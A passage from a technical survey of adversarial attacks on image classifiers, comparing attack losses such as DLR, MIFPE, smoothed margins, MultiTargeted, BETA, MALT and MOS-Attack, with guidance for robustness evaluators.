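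The failure can distort comparisons between models. Under a plain ℓ2 PGD attack, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 percentage points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for zero loss and for kinks in the network, the difference fell to 0.41 points. Adversarially trained networks were much less affected. For one, the full set of corrections lowered accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

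In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) report vanishing gradients in networks that store their weights in very few bits. Attacks that used a temperature succeeded on these networks almost every time.

Text classifiers have a related problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised a film-review classifier's average confidence from 97% to 99.98% by changing only its temperature. Its decisions stayed the same, but its accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, because such attacks choose words by how much they change the probabilities, and the probabilities hardly moved. Normalising gradients during training accidentally produced the same overconfidence.

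### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the hard margin by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits. With z_(k) for the k-th largest logit,

DLR = −( z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

The numerator and the denominator are both differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit changes neither. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both by that constant, which cancels. On a correctly classified input, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

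For a targeted attack, this denominator would cause trouble whenever the target is the third-ranked class, because the ratio would then be −1 whatever the logits were. Croce and Hein therefore use

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

The DLR loss does not use a smooth maximum, so its gradient jumps whenever the second- and third-ranked classes swap places. Its denominator also contributes to the gradient. For the dog picture, with logits of 5.00, 4.10, 4.00 and 1.00, the denominator is 1.00 and the slopes are as follows.

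| | Dog (true) | Cat | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed margin, β = 1 | −1 | +0.51 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Hard margin | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.10 | +1.00 | −0.90 | 0 |

The smoothed margin raises the horse logit almost as strongly as the cat logit. DLR barely lowers the dog logit and pushes the horse logit down, although horse is only 0.10 behind cat. It does this because its formula rewards a large distance between the first and third classes. As the attack nears the decision boundary, DLR's slope for the third class goes to zero and its gradient direction approaches that of the hard margin.

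If the code treated the denominator as a constant, sign steps on DLR would be identical to those on the hard margin. So in an ℓ∞ attack, any difference between their steps comes from the denominator's gradient, unless the logits are so extreme that the margin's own gradient overflows or rounds to zero.

When an attack divides the logits by a quantity computed from them, the gradient of that quantity may sometimes help, as a model with very small logits suggests. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) examined 19 robust CIFAR-10 models, including one that never gave any class a probability above 0.51. APGD on cross-entropy left this model with 52.34% accuracy. Dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplying them by a constant lowered that to 18.29%. The model is too unsure for rounding to zero to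 be the cause, but a β too low for such small logits is a plausible cause. However, the hard margin, whose sign steps don't depend on scale, still left 47.78%, while DLR left 21.33%. Rescaled cross-entropy and DLR both divide by a quantity computed from the logits, so part of their advantage may come from the gradient of that quantity, if Schwinn and colleagues backpropagated through it.

### Rescaling by the current lead

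Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step. Let Δ be the difference between the two largest logits. They calculate that exp(−Δ) rounds to zero when Δ exceeds 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), is

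MIFPE = CE( T z / Δ ), with T = 1

The code treats Δ as a constant, so no gradient flows through it, unlike DLR's denominator. Dividing the logits by Δ puts the top logit exactly 1 above the second, so 1 − p_y can't fall below about 0.27 on a correctly classified input. Dividing by Δ is equivalent to setting the sharpness β to 1/Δ, as Weng and colleagues did for targeted transfer attacks.

Yu and Xu compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The next table gives the remaining accuracy for three CIFAR-10 models with very different logits. One was trained with hypersphere embedding, which normalises features and weights, and another with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The third comes from work on neural level sets.

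| Model | Typical Δ | CE | C-W | DLR | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% |
| TRADES | below 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% |
| Neural level sets | thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% |

Only the level-set model has logits large enough for the whole gradient to round to zero. Croce and Hein had found that nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero and that dividing the logits by a constant fixed the attack. The C-W loss does as well as MIFPE on this model, so avoiding the vanishing gradient accounts for nearly all of MIFPE's improvement over cross-entropy. DLR also avoids it, but the model keeps about five points more accuracy under DLR than under C-W or MIFPE.

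The other two models need a different explanation, because their leads are far too small for the gradient to vanish. Yu and Xu propose ordinary rounding errors. In a two-class calculation with 16-bit numbers, the relative error of the gradient was smallest at about T = 1, and attacks on the TRADES model were also strongest near that value. But when they repeated the attack in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the accuracy under plain PGD hardly changed. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the attack should have improved if these errors had been weakening it.

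The change in sharpness is a better explanation. MIFPE uses β = 0.2 when the true class leads by 5 logits, which blends many rivals, and β = 10 when the lead is 0.1, which concentrates on the closest ones. Yu and Xu traced the true class's lead on images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there, while with MIFPE it crossed zero. They blame rounding errors near the boundary, but a fixed β that is too low to favour the closest rival would produce the same stall.

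They also report that the attack on the TRADES model grew stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient. But they had to shrink the scale to let more logits contribute, which also lowered β, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Across 19 CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ budgets, MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 0.86 to 39.06 percentage points compared with cross-entropy, by 0.01 to 2.24 compared with C-W, and by 0.50 to 5.04 compared with DLR. Its advantage didn't depend on the momentum and the shrinking step size that these attacks used. Without either, it left 53.42% where C-W left 54.23%. (The caption of that comparison names the level-set model, but the figures match TRADES.)

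Cross-entropy and the smoothed margin give the same sign steps at equal sharpness, so MIFPE effectively attacks S_β with β = 1/Δ. Its results therefore show that a blend of rival classes can beat the hard margin on robust models. Ordinary cross-entropy also blends rivals but did worse than C-W on 16 of the 19 models, so the gain depends on a suitable β. Comparing MIFPE with ordinary cross-entropy also compares a β that rises as the attack nears success with a fixed one, although Yu and Xu did not design the comparison for that purpose.

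*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces T = 1 with the value that makes the cross-entropy gradient as large as possible at each step. Before the attack succeeds, this means maximising c(1 − p_y), where c = T/Δ is the factor that multiplies the logits. The best T is about 1.28 with two classes and about 2.1 with nine tied rivals. The formula for the best T contains sums that depend on T, so an implementation has to solve it numerically. The new rule never improved on T = 1 by as much as 0.2 points, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models. The exact value of T seems to matter little once the logits are divided by Δ.

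### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator can count the correctly classified images whose entire gradient is exactly zero. Zeros at single pixels mean less, because some pixels may have no influence. If cross-entropy gives many zero gradients and the hard margin gives few, rounding is the cause, and the evaluator can fix it by switching to the smoothed margin or dividing the logits. If both give zeros, the problem is in the network or the code, for example an operation that has no useful derivative, and changing the objective won't help. The evaluator then needs a smooth substitute for that operation or an attack that doesn't use gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes an automatic test for unavailable gradients. The evaluator can also count the images on which p_y is exactly 1, because the cross-entropy gradient may have lost the true class's part there even if it isn't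 zero.

An evaluator can test whether an attack depends on the scale of the logits by dividing them by 10, 100 and 1,000, and by multiplying them by 10. Rescaling can't change the model's true robust accuracy, so any change in measured accuracy comes from the attack. Raina and colleagues urge researchers to include a test of this kind in every robustness evaluation of a language model. A drop in measured accuracy after multiplication suggests that β was too low. A drop after division can come from rounding or from a β that was too high. To distinguish these causes, the evaluator can run the stable smoothed margin at the matching sharpness, which is β = 0.1 for cross-entropy on logits divided by 10. If the two attacks agree at every scale, the evaluator only has to choose a better β. If cross-entropy is weaker at the original scale, rounding is damaging its gradient and the smoothed margin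 should replace it.

**A rising loss with a flat margin.** The attack should record both its objective and the hard margin M at each step. With ten classes and β = 1, S_β can rise by up to 2.20 while M stays the same, because the attack is raising the logits of rivals below the top one. The evaluator should then raise β, finish the run on M, or target individual rivals. If neither quantity rises, the step size or the gradient is the more likely cause. M may also become positive during the run, but the attack still ends on a correctly classified image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports that many attacks return their last point and discard adversarial examples found earlier. Storing the point with the highest M fixes this.

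## Attacking each rival class in turn instead of smoothing

An attacker can also avoid the jumps in the hard margin's gradient by removing the maximum instead of smoothing it. The attack runs once for each rival class, raises only that rival's gap, and keeps the best result. It needs no sharpness parameter, but the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

The method works because the order of two maxima doesn't matter:

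max over x′ of ( max over j ≠ y of m_j(x′) ) = max over j ≠ y of ( max over x′ of m_j(x′) )

Here x′ ranges over the inputs that the budget allows. Both sides equal the largest gap over all pairs of a rival and an allowed input. The left side describes one attack on the hard margin, and the right side describes K − 1 attacks on single gaps. The maximum over x′ can't be swapped with log-sum-exp in the same way, because S_β combines all the gaps at one input, and the best input for one rival is usually not the best for another.

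### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues' version, MultiTargeted, picks a rival j, starts from a random point in the ball and climbs the gradient of z_j − z_y, projecting back into the ball after each step. If the model misclassifies any point along the way, even as a class other than j, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise it tries further random starts or moves on to the next rival. It uses the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1, which drops to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 three quarters of the way through.

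For a linear model, running the attack once per rival class provably always finds the best possible perturbation. The gap between each rival's score and the true class's score is a linear function of the input, with the same gradient everywhere, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum over the perturbation ball from any starting point. The hard margin, cross-entropy and the smoothed margin are convex functions of the input, which can have several separate local maxima at the edge of the ball, and the starting point determines which one the attack reaches.

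Smoothing changes which starting points lead to which peak, and this can help or hurt the attack. Suppose the input is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and there are two rival classes. Their gaps are −0.6 + 0.4δ and −0.6 − 0.8δ in case 1, and −0.9 + 0.8δ and −0.3 − 0.4δ in case 2. In both cases only the second rival can overtake the true class, and only near δ = −1. The table gives the share of random starts from which an attack with small steps ends at the wrong edge, δ = 1.

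| Objective | Case 1: the steeper gap can succeed | Case 2: the shallower gap can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard margin | 50% | 25% |
| Smoothed margin, β = 10 | 47% | 28% |
| Smoothed margin, β = 1 | 21% | 54% |
| Smoothed margin, β = 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Each gap separately | 0% | 0% |

A low β favours the rival whose gap rises faster, which helps in case 1 and hurts in case 2.

Gowal and colleagues measured how often ordinary PGD fails in this way on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. With two random starts, PGD found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two rivals could overtake the true class. Good classifiers have few rival classes that can overtake the true one, so PGD fails this way more often as models improve.

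The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because they are not linear. In experiments with equal numbers of gradient evaluations, MultiTargeted reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. For a TRADES model, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On MNIST, PGD did better, reducing robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

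Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. The logits of the CIFAR-10 models were nearly linear within the ball, and MultiTargeted with one start per rival beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. The MNIST model's logits were not nearly linear, so an attack on it gained more from extra random starts than from separate targets. MultiTargeted was again the stronger attack on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

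### BETA and Proposition 1

BETA, the attack by Robey and colleagues, works on all the rivals in parallel, keeping a separate altered copy of the input for each. At every step, it uses the optimiser RMSprop to move each copy along the gradient of its rival's gap, then projects the copy back into the ball and the valid range. After the last step, it returns the copy with the largest gap. Apart from the optimiser and the order of the loops, this is MultiTargeted with one start per rival.

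Their Proposition 1 is the guarantee from the first section that maximizing the gap over all rivals and allowed inputs finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If the largest gap is positive, a rival outscores the true class at the maximizing input, so the model misclassifies that input. Otherwise, no rival outscores the true class at any allowed input, so the model is correct throughout the ball.

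Robey and colleagues point out that Proposition 1 holds for any network, while the theorem for MultiTargeted covers only linear models. But the theorem shows that gradient ascent reaches the maximum, whereas Proposition 1 assumes that the attacker has already found it. Proposition 1 also applies to an attack on the hard margin, which has the same maximum, so it gives no reason to prefer separate runs.

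### The case against surrogates

Robey and colleagues object to cross-entropy mainly because an attack can raise this upper bound on the error without causing an error. They add that training on such perturbations doesn't guarantee a more robust model.

Sharper smoothing removes much of this objection. With ten classes and β = 20, for example, the exact maximiser of S_β has a hard margin at most 0.11 logits below the best attainable. BETA has no such shortfall in theory, but both guarantees assume exact maximisation, so the choice depends on how close real attacks come to the maximum and how much compute they need.

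On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps per rival class left robust accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, and ran 5.11 times faster on average. But targeted APGD with the same number of steps matched BETA on one model and was slightly stronger on the other eight. BETA's good results therefore seem to come from attacking every rival, which AutoAttack also does on ten-class models, rather than from its optimiser or its new formulation.

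Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a larger benefit from separate targets in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. With 20 steps per run on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy succeeded on 48.27% of images, the hard margin on 49.13%, and attacking each rival separately on 51.36%. However, the separate attacks used up to nine times as many gradients, so a fairer test would have given the other two attacks nine starts each.

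### One model under fifteen attacks

The table combines results from three papers, all for attacks on the same CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The PGD and PMA results come from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the 100-step APGD results from Al-Najjar and Jelasity, and the results for the two 30-step attacks from Robey and colleagues. The second column gives the maximum number of gradients each attack computes per image.

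| Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.31% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.28% |
| APGD, DLR first, then cross-entropy | 100 | 69.55% |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 68.23% |
| PGD, hard margin | 100 | 68.22% |
| PGD, probability margin | 100 | 68.10% |
| APGD, cross-entropy first, then DLR | 100 | 67.67% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 100 | 67.51% |
| PGD, alternating objectives | 100 | 67.46% |
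| APGD, cross-entropy first, then DLR, stabilised | about 100 | 67.44% |
| BETA, 30 steps per rival | 270 | 67.37% |
| Targeted APGD, 30 steps per rival | 270 | 67.33% |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | 67.31% |
| Targeted APGD, 100 steps per rival | 900 | 67.29% |

One test image is worth 0.01 points, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to random starting points.

Cross-entropy at β = 1 does about three points worse than targeted APGD, and the hard margin does about one point worse. For sign steps, MIFPE is the smoothed margin with β set to one over the current lead. It comes within 0.22 points of targeted APGD with a ninth of the maximum number of gradients. On this model, the objection to surrogates therefore applies much more to ordinary cross-entropy than to a smoothed margin with a suitable β.

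Targeted APGD tries nine target classes but took only about seven times as long as APGD on cross-entropy, probably because it skips images once an attack on them has succeeded. The stabilised attack took 275 seconds, compared with 272 for APGD on cross-entropy. It came within 0.13 points of targeted APGD on models for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but the gap was 0.70 points on a model for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

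Xie and colleagues tested 29 robust models. On the 18 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the hard margin always beat cross-entropy under PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the two losses differed by at most 0.35 points on seven of 11 models. The next table shows three of the ImageNet models, attacked with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, hard margin | PGD, MIFPE | AutoAttack |
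|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.31% | 57.58% | 57.26% |
| RWRN-101-2 | 51.02% | 51.22% | 49.29% | 48.96% |
| "Mixing" | 67.55% | 59.79% | 62.53% | 58.31% |

On ten of the 11 models, MIFPE came within 0.23 to 0.53 points of AutoAttack with a single run of 100 steps. These results are strong evidence that blending the rivals can work well even with 1,000 classes. The exception was the model labeled "Mixing" in the paper, where MIFPE was 4.22 points weaker than AutoAttack and the hard margin worked better. Cross-entropy was even weaker than MIFPE on that model, so a much higher β might have helped. An evaluator who uses only one rule for β can therefore badly overestimate robustness on an unusual model.

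The probability margin in these comparisons is the best rival's probability minus the true class's. Attacks using it reduced robust accuracy more than those using cross-entropy, DLR or the hard margin on all 29 models. Carlini and Wagner's candidate f2 is the same function cut off at zero, and it failed in 22% of their cases. The function's gradient nearly vanishes when a model is very confident, as ordinary networks often are. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident.

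For the dog picture, the slopes of the probability margin are −0.37 for dog, +0.30 for cat, +0.07 for horse and +0.003 for ship. If p_max is the leading rival's probability, the slope for any other rival j is p_j(p_y − p_max). These slopes shrink to zero as p_max approaches p_y, so the objective blends the rivals early in the attack and concentrates on the leading one near the boundary. Its gradient still jumps when a different rival takes the lead.

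### Switching from cross-entropy to a margin

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* divides a run into equal stages with different losses. Across 25 robust models, running 50 steps on cross-entropy and then 50 on the C-W loss beat the better of the two single losses by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from C-W to DLR changed the result by at most 0.06 points.

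These results can be read as the effect of raising β from 1 to a very high value during the run, although the paper doesn't describe them that way. The cross-entropy stage brings several rivals closer, and the C-W stage pushes the input over the boundary with the closest one. This would also explain why switching from C-W to DLR achieves nothing, since neither loss blends the rivals as cross-entropy does.

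The paper itself suggests another explanation, that the first stage acts as a more elaborate way of choosing a starting point for the second. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations because no run started with C-W and finished with cross-entropy.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested both orders, but their first phase only computes the starting gradient with one loss, and the main loop then uses the other. Starting with cross-entropy improved DLR by 0.56 points on the WideResNet-28-10, and starting with DLR improved cross-entropy by 0.73 points. The second improvement doesn't fit the idea of a rising β.

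A more likely explanation is the size of APGD's first step. The step is twice the budget, so it moves every input value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. The first gradient therefore determines which corner of the ball the rest of the attack starts from, and a different loss can lead to a better corner.

The stabilised version adds a few early steps that maximise the negated targeted DLR loss for the class with the tenth-highest logit. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as moving away from that class. If the code also differentiates the loss's denominator, then while the true class leads, the slope is negative for the true logit, zero for the second-highest logit, and positive for the third and fourth. These steps would therefore lower the true class and raise two rivals behind the strongest one. This would be a form of early blending, which fits the interpretation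 in terms of β.

### Choosing which rivals to attack

With many classes, attacking every rival takes too much computation, so attacks usually target only the rivals with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues found that MultiTargeted, attacking only the top two rivals, beat ordinary PGD on all three of their ImageNet models and on three of four CIFAR-10 models. Gao and colleagues rank the rivals by their logits on the original image, attack the first few in order and stop at the first success. The amount of computation then depends on the number of targets rather than the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, this took 98.51% less time than attacking every rival.

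The rival with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. In the two-pixel example, cat trails dog by 0.90 and horse trails by 1.00, so ranking by logit puts cat first. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing both pixels by one level in the best direction for each rival narrows the cat gap by 0.05 and the horse gap by 0.19. Overtaking dog therefore takes a budget of 18 levels for cat but only 5.3 for horse.

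Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank rivals by dividing each gap by the length of its gradient. They derive the rule for linear models with an ℓ2 budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the matching divisor is the sum of the absolute slopes, as in the two-pixel example. MALT computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the best nine. In two of their ImageNet examples, the successful targets had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack never targeted them.

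MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and it broke a few more on most models. The difference was at most 0.07 points, so a better choice of targets mainly saves time. MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Scoring all 1,000 classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one model tested.

The smoothed margin also partly accounts for steepness. Its weights depend only on the gaps, but they multiply the gradients, so when two rivals have equal gaps, the one with the steeper gap has more influence. This is why the smoothed attack at β = 1 moved towards horse in the two-pixel example.

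### Cost and choice of attack

The table gives the maximum number of gradients per image, with 100 steps per run unless it says otherwise.

| Attack | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed margin, one run | 100 | 100 |
| Smoothed margin, three values of β | 300 | 300 |
| BETA, 30 steps per rival | 270 | 29,970 |
| Every rival separately | 900 | 99,900 |
| Nine rivals with the highest logits | 900 | 900 |
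| Nine rivals chosen by MALT | no benefit | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | 1,900 |

AutoAttack evaluates the model up to 5,927 more times without computing a gradient, mostly for its random search. Melamed and colleagues count a forward pass (computing the logits) and a backward pass (computing the gradient) equally, for a total of 9,727 passes for AutoAttack and 1,900 for MALT.

With about ten classes, it is sensible to run the smoothed margin first and then attack every rival class on the images it doesn't break. On the WideResNet-28-10, a first run as strong as MIFPE would leave 73% of the correctly classified images unbroken, and the whole procedure would need at most 757 gradients per correctly classified image on average. Most of those gradients would go to the images left after the first run, because an attack can't stop early on an image that it never breaks.

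With 1,000 classes, the evaluator can again start with the smoothed margin and then attack nine rivals chosen by MALT. This takes at most 1,100 gradients per image, or 5.5 million for a test set of 5,000 images. Attacking every rival would take up to 500 million. Between these extremes, the number of rivals attacked should depend on the available compute, and MALT's ranking becomes useful when there isn't enough to attack them all.

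If there is only enough compute for one run, the smoothed margin with β adapted to the logits is a better choice than ordinary cross-entropy. Targeting each rival class separately on a small sample of images is still worthwhile, to detect models on which the smoothed attack fails. Cutting the number of steps also weakens the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and left out the attack that looks for the smallest change. Its reported robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The paper's results can be compared with one another, since all the models faced the same attack, but not with the leaderboard's figures.

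A published robustness figure should come from a combination of different attacks. Xie and colleagues combined PMA, their strongest single attack, with a targeted APGD attack. The combination reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on every model they compared, and it took a quarter of the time. A sequence of 17 attacks gave robust accuracies 0.07 to 0.99 points below AutoAttack's on the ten CIFAR-10 models, with the largest difference again on a model labelled "Mixing".

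The case for a single run is much stronger in adversarial training, which needs a new perturbation for every image on each pass through the training set. Ten steps on the smoothed margin take ten gradients per image, while ten steps of BETA take 90 with ten classes and 9,990 with 1,000 classes. The smoothed version of BETA needs just as many, since it still computes a perturbation for every rival before weighting them.

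Robey and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step BETA and another with ten-step PGD on cross-entropy. At the end of training, the BETA model kept 44.12% accuracy under APGD and the PGD model kept 42.62%. The PGD model had become less robust late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. At each run's best checkpoint, the BETA model kept 44.32% and the PGD model kept 44.36%. Training with PGD and keeping the best checkpoint can therefore give about the same robustness as BETA while using a ninth of the attack gradients.

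## Smoothing other maxima and minima in an attack

Log-sum-exp can smooth any maximum or minimum, and attacks contain several besides those taken over rival classes. An attack may combine several losses, minimise the largest pixel change, or try to overturn a majority vote. In each case it matters whether the terms share a scale. One β suits all the gaps between logits because they share a scale, but different losses may not, and a single β can then leave some with no influence.

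### Several losses at once

Guo and colleagues presented MOS-Attack at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. It is based on the idea that an input is more likely to fool a model if it scores highly on several surrogates at once.

Let L_1, …, L_n be the losses and δ_1, …, δ_q several perturbations of the same image. A loss only needs one perturbation that makes it large, so its score is its highest value over the perturbations. The attack raises the lowest score:

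maximise min over i of ( max over k of L_i(δ_k) )

Both operations need smoothing. Log-sum-exp replaces the inner maximum and gives each loss the score

A_i = (1/β) log Σ_k exp(β L_i(δ_k))

A smooth minimum is log-sum-exp with the signs reversed, −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(−β A_i). By the definition of A_i, exp(−β A_i) is 1 divided by Σ_k exp(β L_i(δ_k)). Substituting this gives the objective of MOS-Attack:

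G_β = −(1/β) log Σ_i [ 1 / Σ_k exp(β L_i(δ_k)) ]

The smooth maximum is too high by at most log(q)/β, and the smooth minimum is too low by at most log(n)/β. With eight losses and five perturbations, G_β is therefore at most 2.08/β below the unsmoothed objective and at most 1.61/β above it.

With a single perturbation δ, the inner sum has one term and the objective becomes

G_β = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(−β L_i(δ))

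Its gradient is a weighted average of the losses' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−β L_i), so the lowest loss gets the most weight.

One step in Guo and colleagues' derivation doesn't hold for every loss. They start from Tchebycheff scalarization, a standard way to merge several objectives into one, which uses each objective's absolute distance from a reference value. They set the reference to zero and drop the absolute value, which makes no difference for positive losses. But it changes the objective for the hard margin and the DLR loss, which are negative until the attack succeeds. The resulting formula suits an attack better than the original, because keeping the absolute value would have rewarded the attack for lowering these losses.

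The full version, MOS-8, uses cross-entropy, the hard margin, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy that adds a term for the probability of the most likely wrong class, and four losses that automated searches found. Guo and colleagues ran it for 50 APGD steps on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. All eight losses depend on the same logits, so the attack needs only one backward pass through the network for each perturbation at each step.

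The next table gives results for the WideResNet-28-10 from the previous section. The success rates include images that the model misclassifies without an attack, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. ACG is a variant of APGD that uses conjugate gradients.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, five starts | 250 | 29.91% | 70.09% |
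| ACG on the hard margin, five starts | 500 | 31.92% | 68.08% |
| MOS-8, one perturbation | 50 | 32.25% | 67.75% |
| Eight separate APGD attacks, one per loss | 400 | 32.44% | 67.56% |
| MOS-8, eight perturbations | 400 | 32.47% | 67.53% |
| MOS-8, five perturbations | 250 | 32.49% | 67.51% |
| Eight separate APGD attacks, five starts each | 2,000 | 32.67% | 67.33% |

MOS-8 with five perturbations beat the eight separate attacks by 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000. It did better on ten of the 17 models and worse on seven, and the results never differed by more than 0.20 points. The combined objective therefore mostly saves computation. With one perturbation and 50 gradients, it was stronger than ACG with 500 gradients on every model.

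However, a single loss can be just as effective. PGD on MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy, also left this model with 67.51% accuracy and used 100 gradients.

### When the losses have different scales

Multiplying a loss by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change a sign-step attack on that loss alone, but it changes the weights in a smooth minimum because they depend on the raw values of the losses. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a small smoothing parameter μ (equal to 1/β) amplifies even small differences between objectives.

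The dog picture, with logits of 5.00, 4.10, 4.00 and 1.00, shows how far apart the losses can be. The table gives the weights in a smooth minimum over six of the eight losses, leaving out the last two searched losses, whose values lie between 0 and 3.

| Loss | Value | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Hard margin | −0.90 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
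| DLR | −0.90 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| First searched loss | 22,126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second searched loss | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The first searched loss is Σ exp(10 p_j / p_max), where p_max is the highest probability. The leading class alone contributes exp(10), about 22,026, so this loss has no weight at any ordinary β. It begins to matter only when β is below about 0.0003, and then it dominates, with a slope of −383 for the dog logit, compared with −1 for the hard margin, so no single β lets all eight losses contribute.

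Before the attack succeeds, the hard margin and DLR are negative and the other six losses are positive, so at a high β the attack follows only the hard margin and DLR until the model misclassifies the input. An advantage of the smooth minimum G_β is that it is never above the hard margin. With one perturbation, a positive G_β therefore guarantees that the model misclassifies the input, which a positive smoothed margin doesn't.

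Guo and colleagues also built two attacks that each use three losses. MOS-3 uses cross-entropy, the hard margin and DLR, and MOS-3* uses the last three searched losses, which have similar scales. The table gives success rates with one start or one perturbation, so each attack used 50 gradients.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | MOS-3 | MOS-8 | MOS-3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first WideResNet-70-16 | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.33% | 33.51% |
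| CIFAR-10, second WideResNet-70-16 | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.72% | 33.91% |
| CIFAR-10, third WideResNet-70-16 | 30.45% | 30.23% | 32.79% | 33.03% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 59.02% | 58.82% | 60.76% | 60.86% |

Dropping five losses made the attack slightly stronger on all four models, which would be expected if mismatched scales were weakening MOS-8. But the searched losses were also the strongest individually, so the choice of losses may explain the improvement. MOS-3 did worse than cross-entropy on every model, which is harder to explain because at a high β it should behave like an attack on the hard margin or DLR, which usually beats cross-entropy.

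The value of μ might help to explain this, but the paper doesn't give it. Guo and colleagues call their framework parameter-free and don't report testing different values of μ. They don't mention rescaling the losses during the attack, although they rescale them to a common range in a later analysis of which losses go together.

In that analysis, 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples did well on all eight losses. Among the rest, the most common patterns separated the first two searched losses from the other six. A likely reason is that only those two losses leave the true class out of their formulas. They reward any uncertain prediction, even a correct one.

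Weighting the losses is the obvious way to correct for their different scales. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) multiplies each objective by its own weight before applying log-sum-exp, whereas Guo and colleagues set every weight to 1. An evaluator could instead standardize each loss using its mean and standard deviation over a sample of images. *Few for Many* (2024), which introduced the set-based objective that MOS-Attack adapts, allows a separate smoothing parameter for each objective's inner operation. These parameters can't correct the scales when there is only one perturbation, because the inner operation then has a single term and its smoothing parameter cancels.

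### The largest pixel change

Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest adversarial change involves another maximum when it measures distance in ℓ∞. They first tried minimising c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, where the last term is the largest change to any value in the image, and found that this worked very badly. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, ‖δ‖∞ penalises only the first. A step that reduces the first can increase the second past it, and the next step can do the reverse, so the search oscillates.

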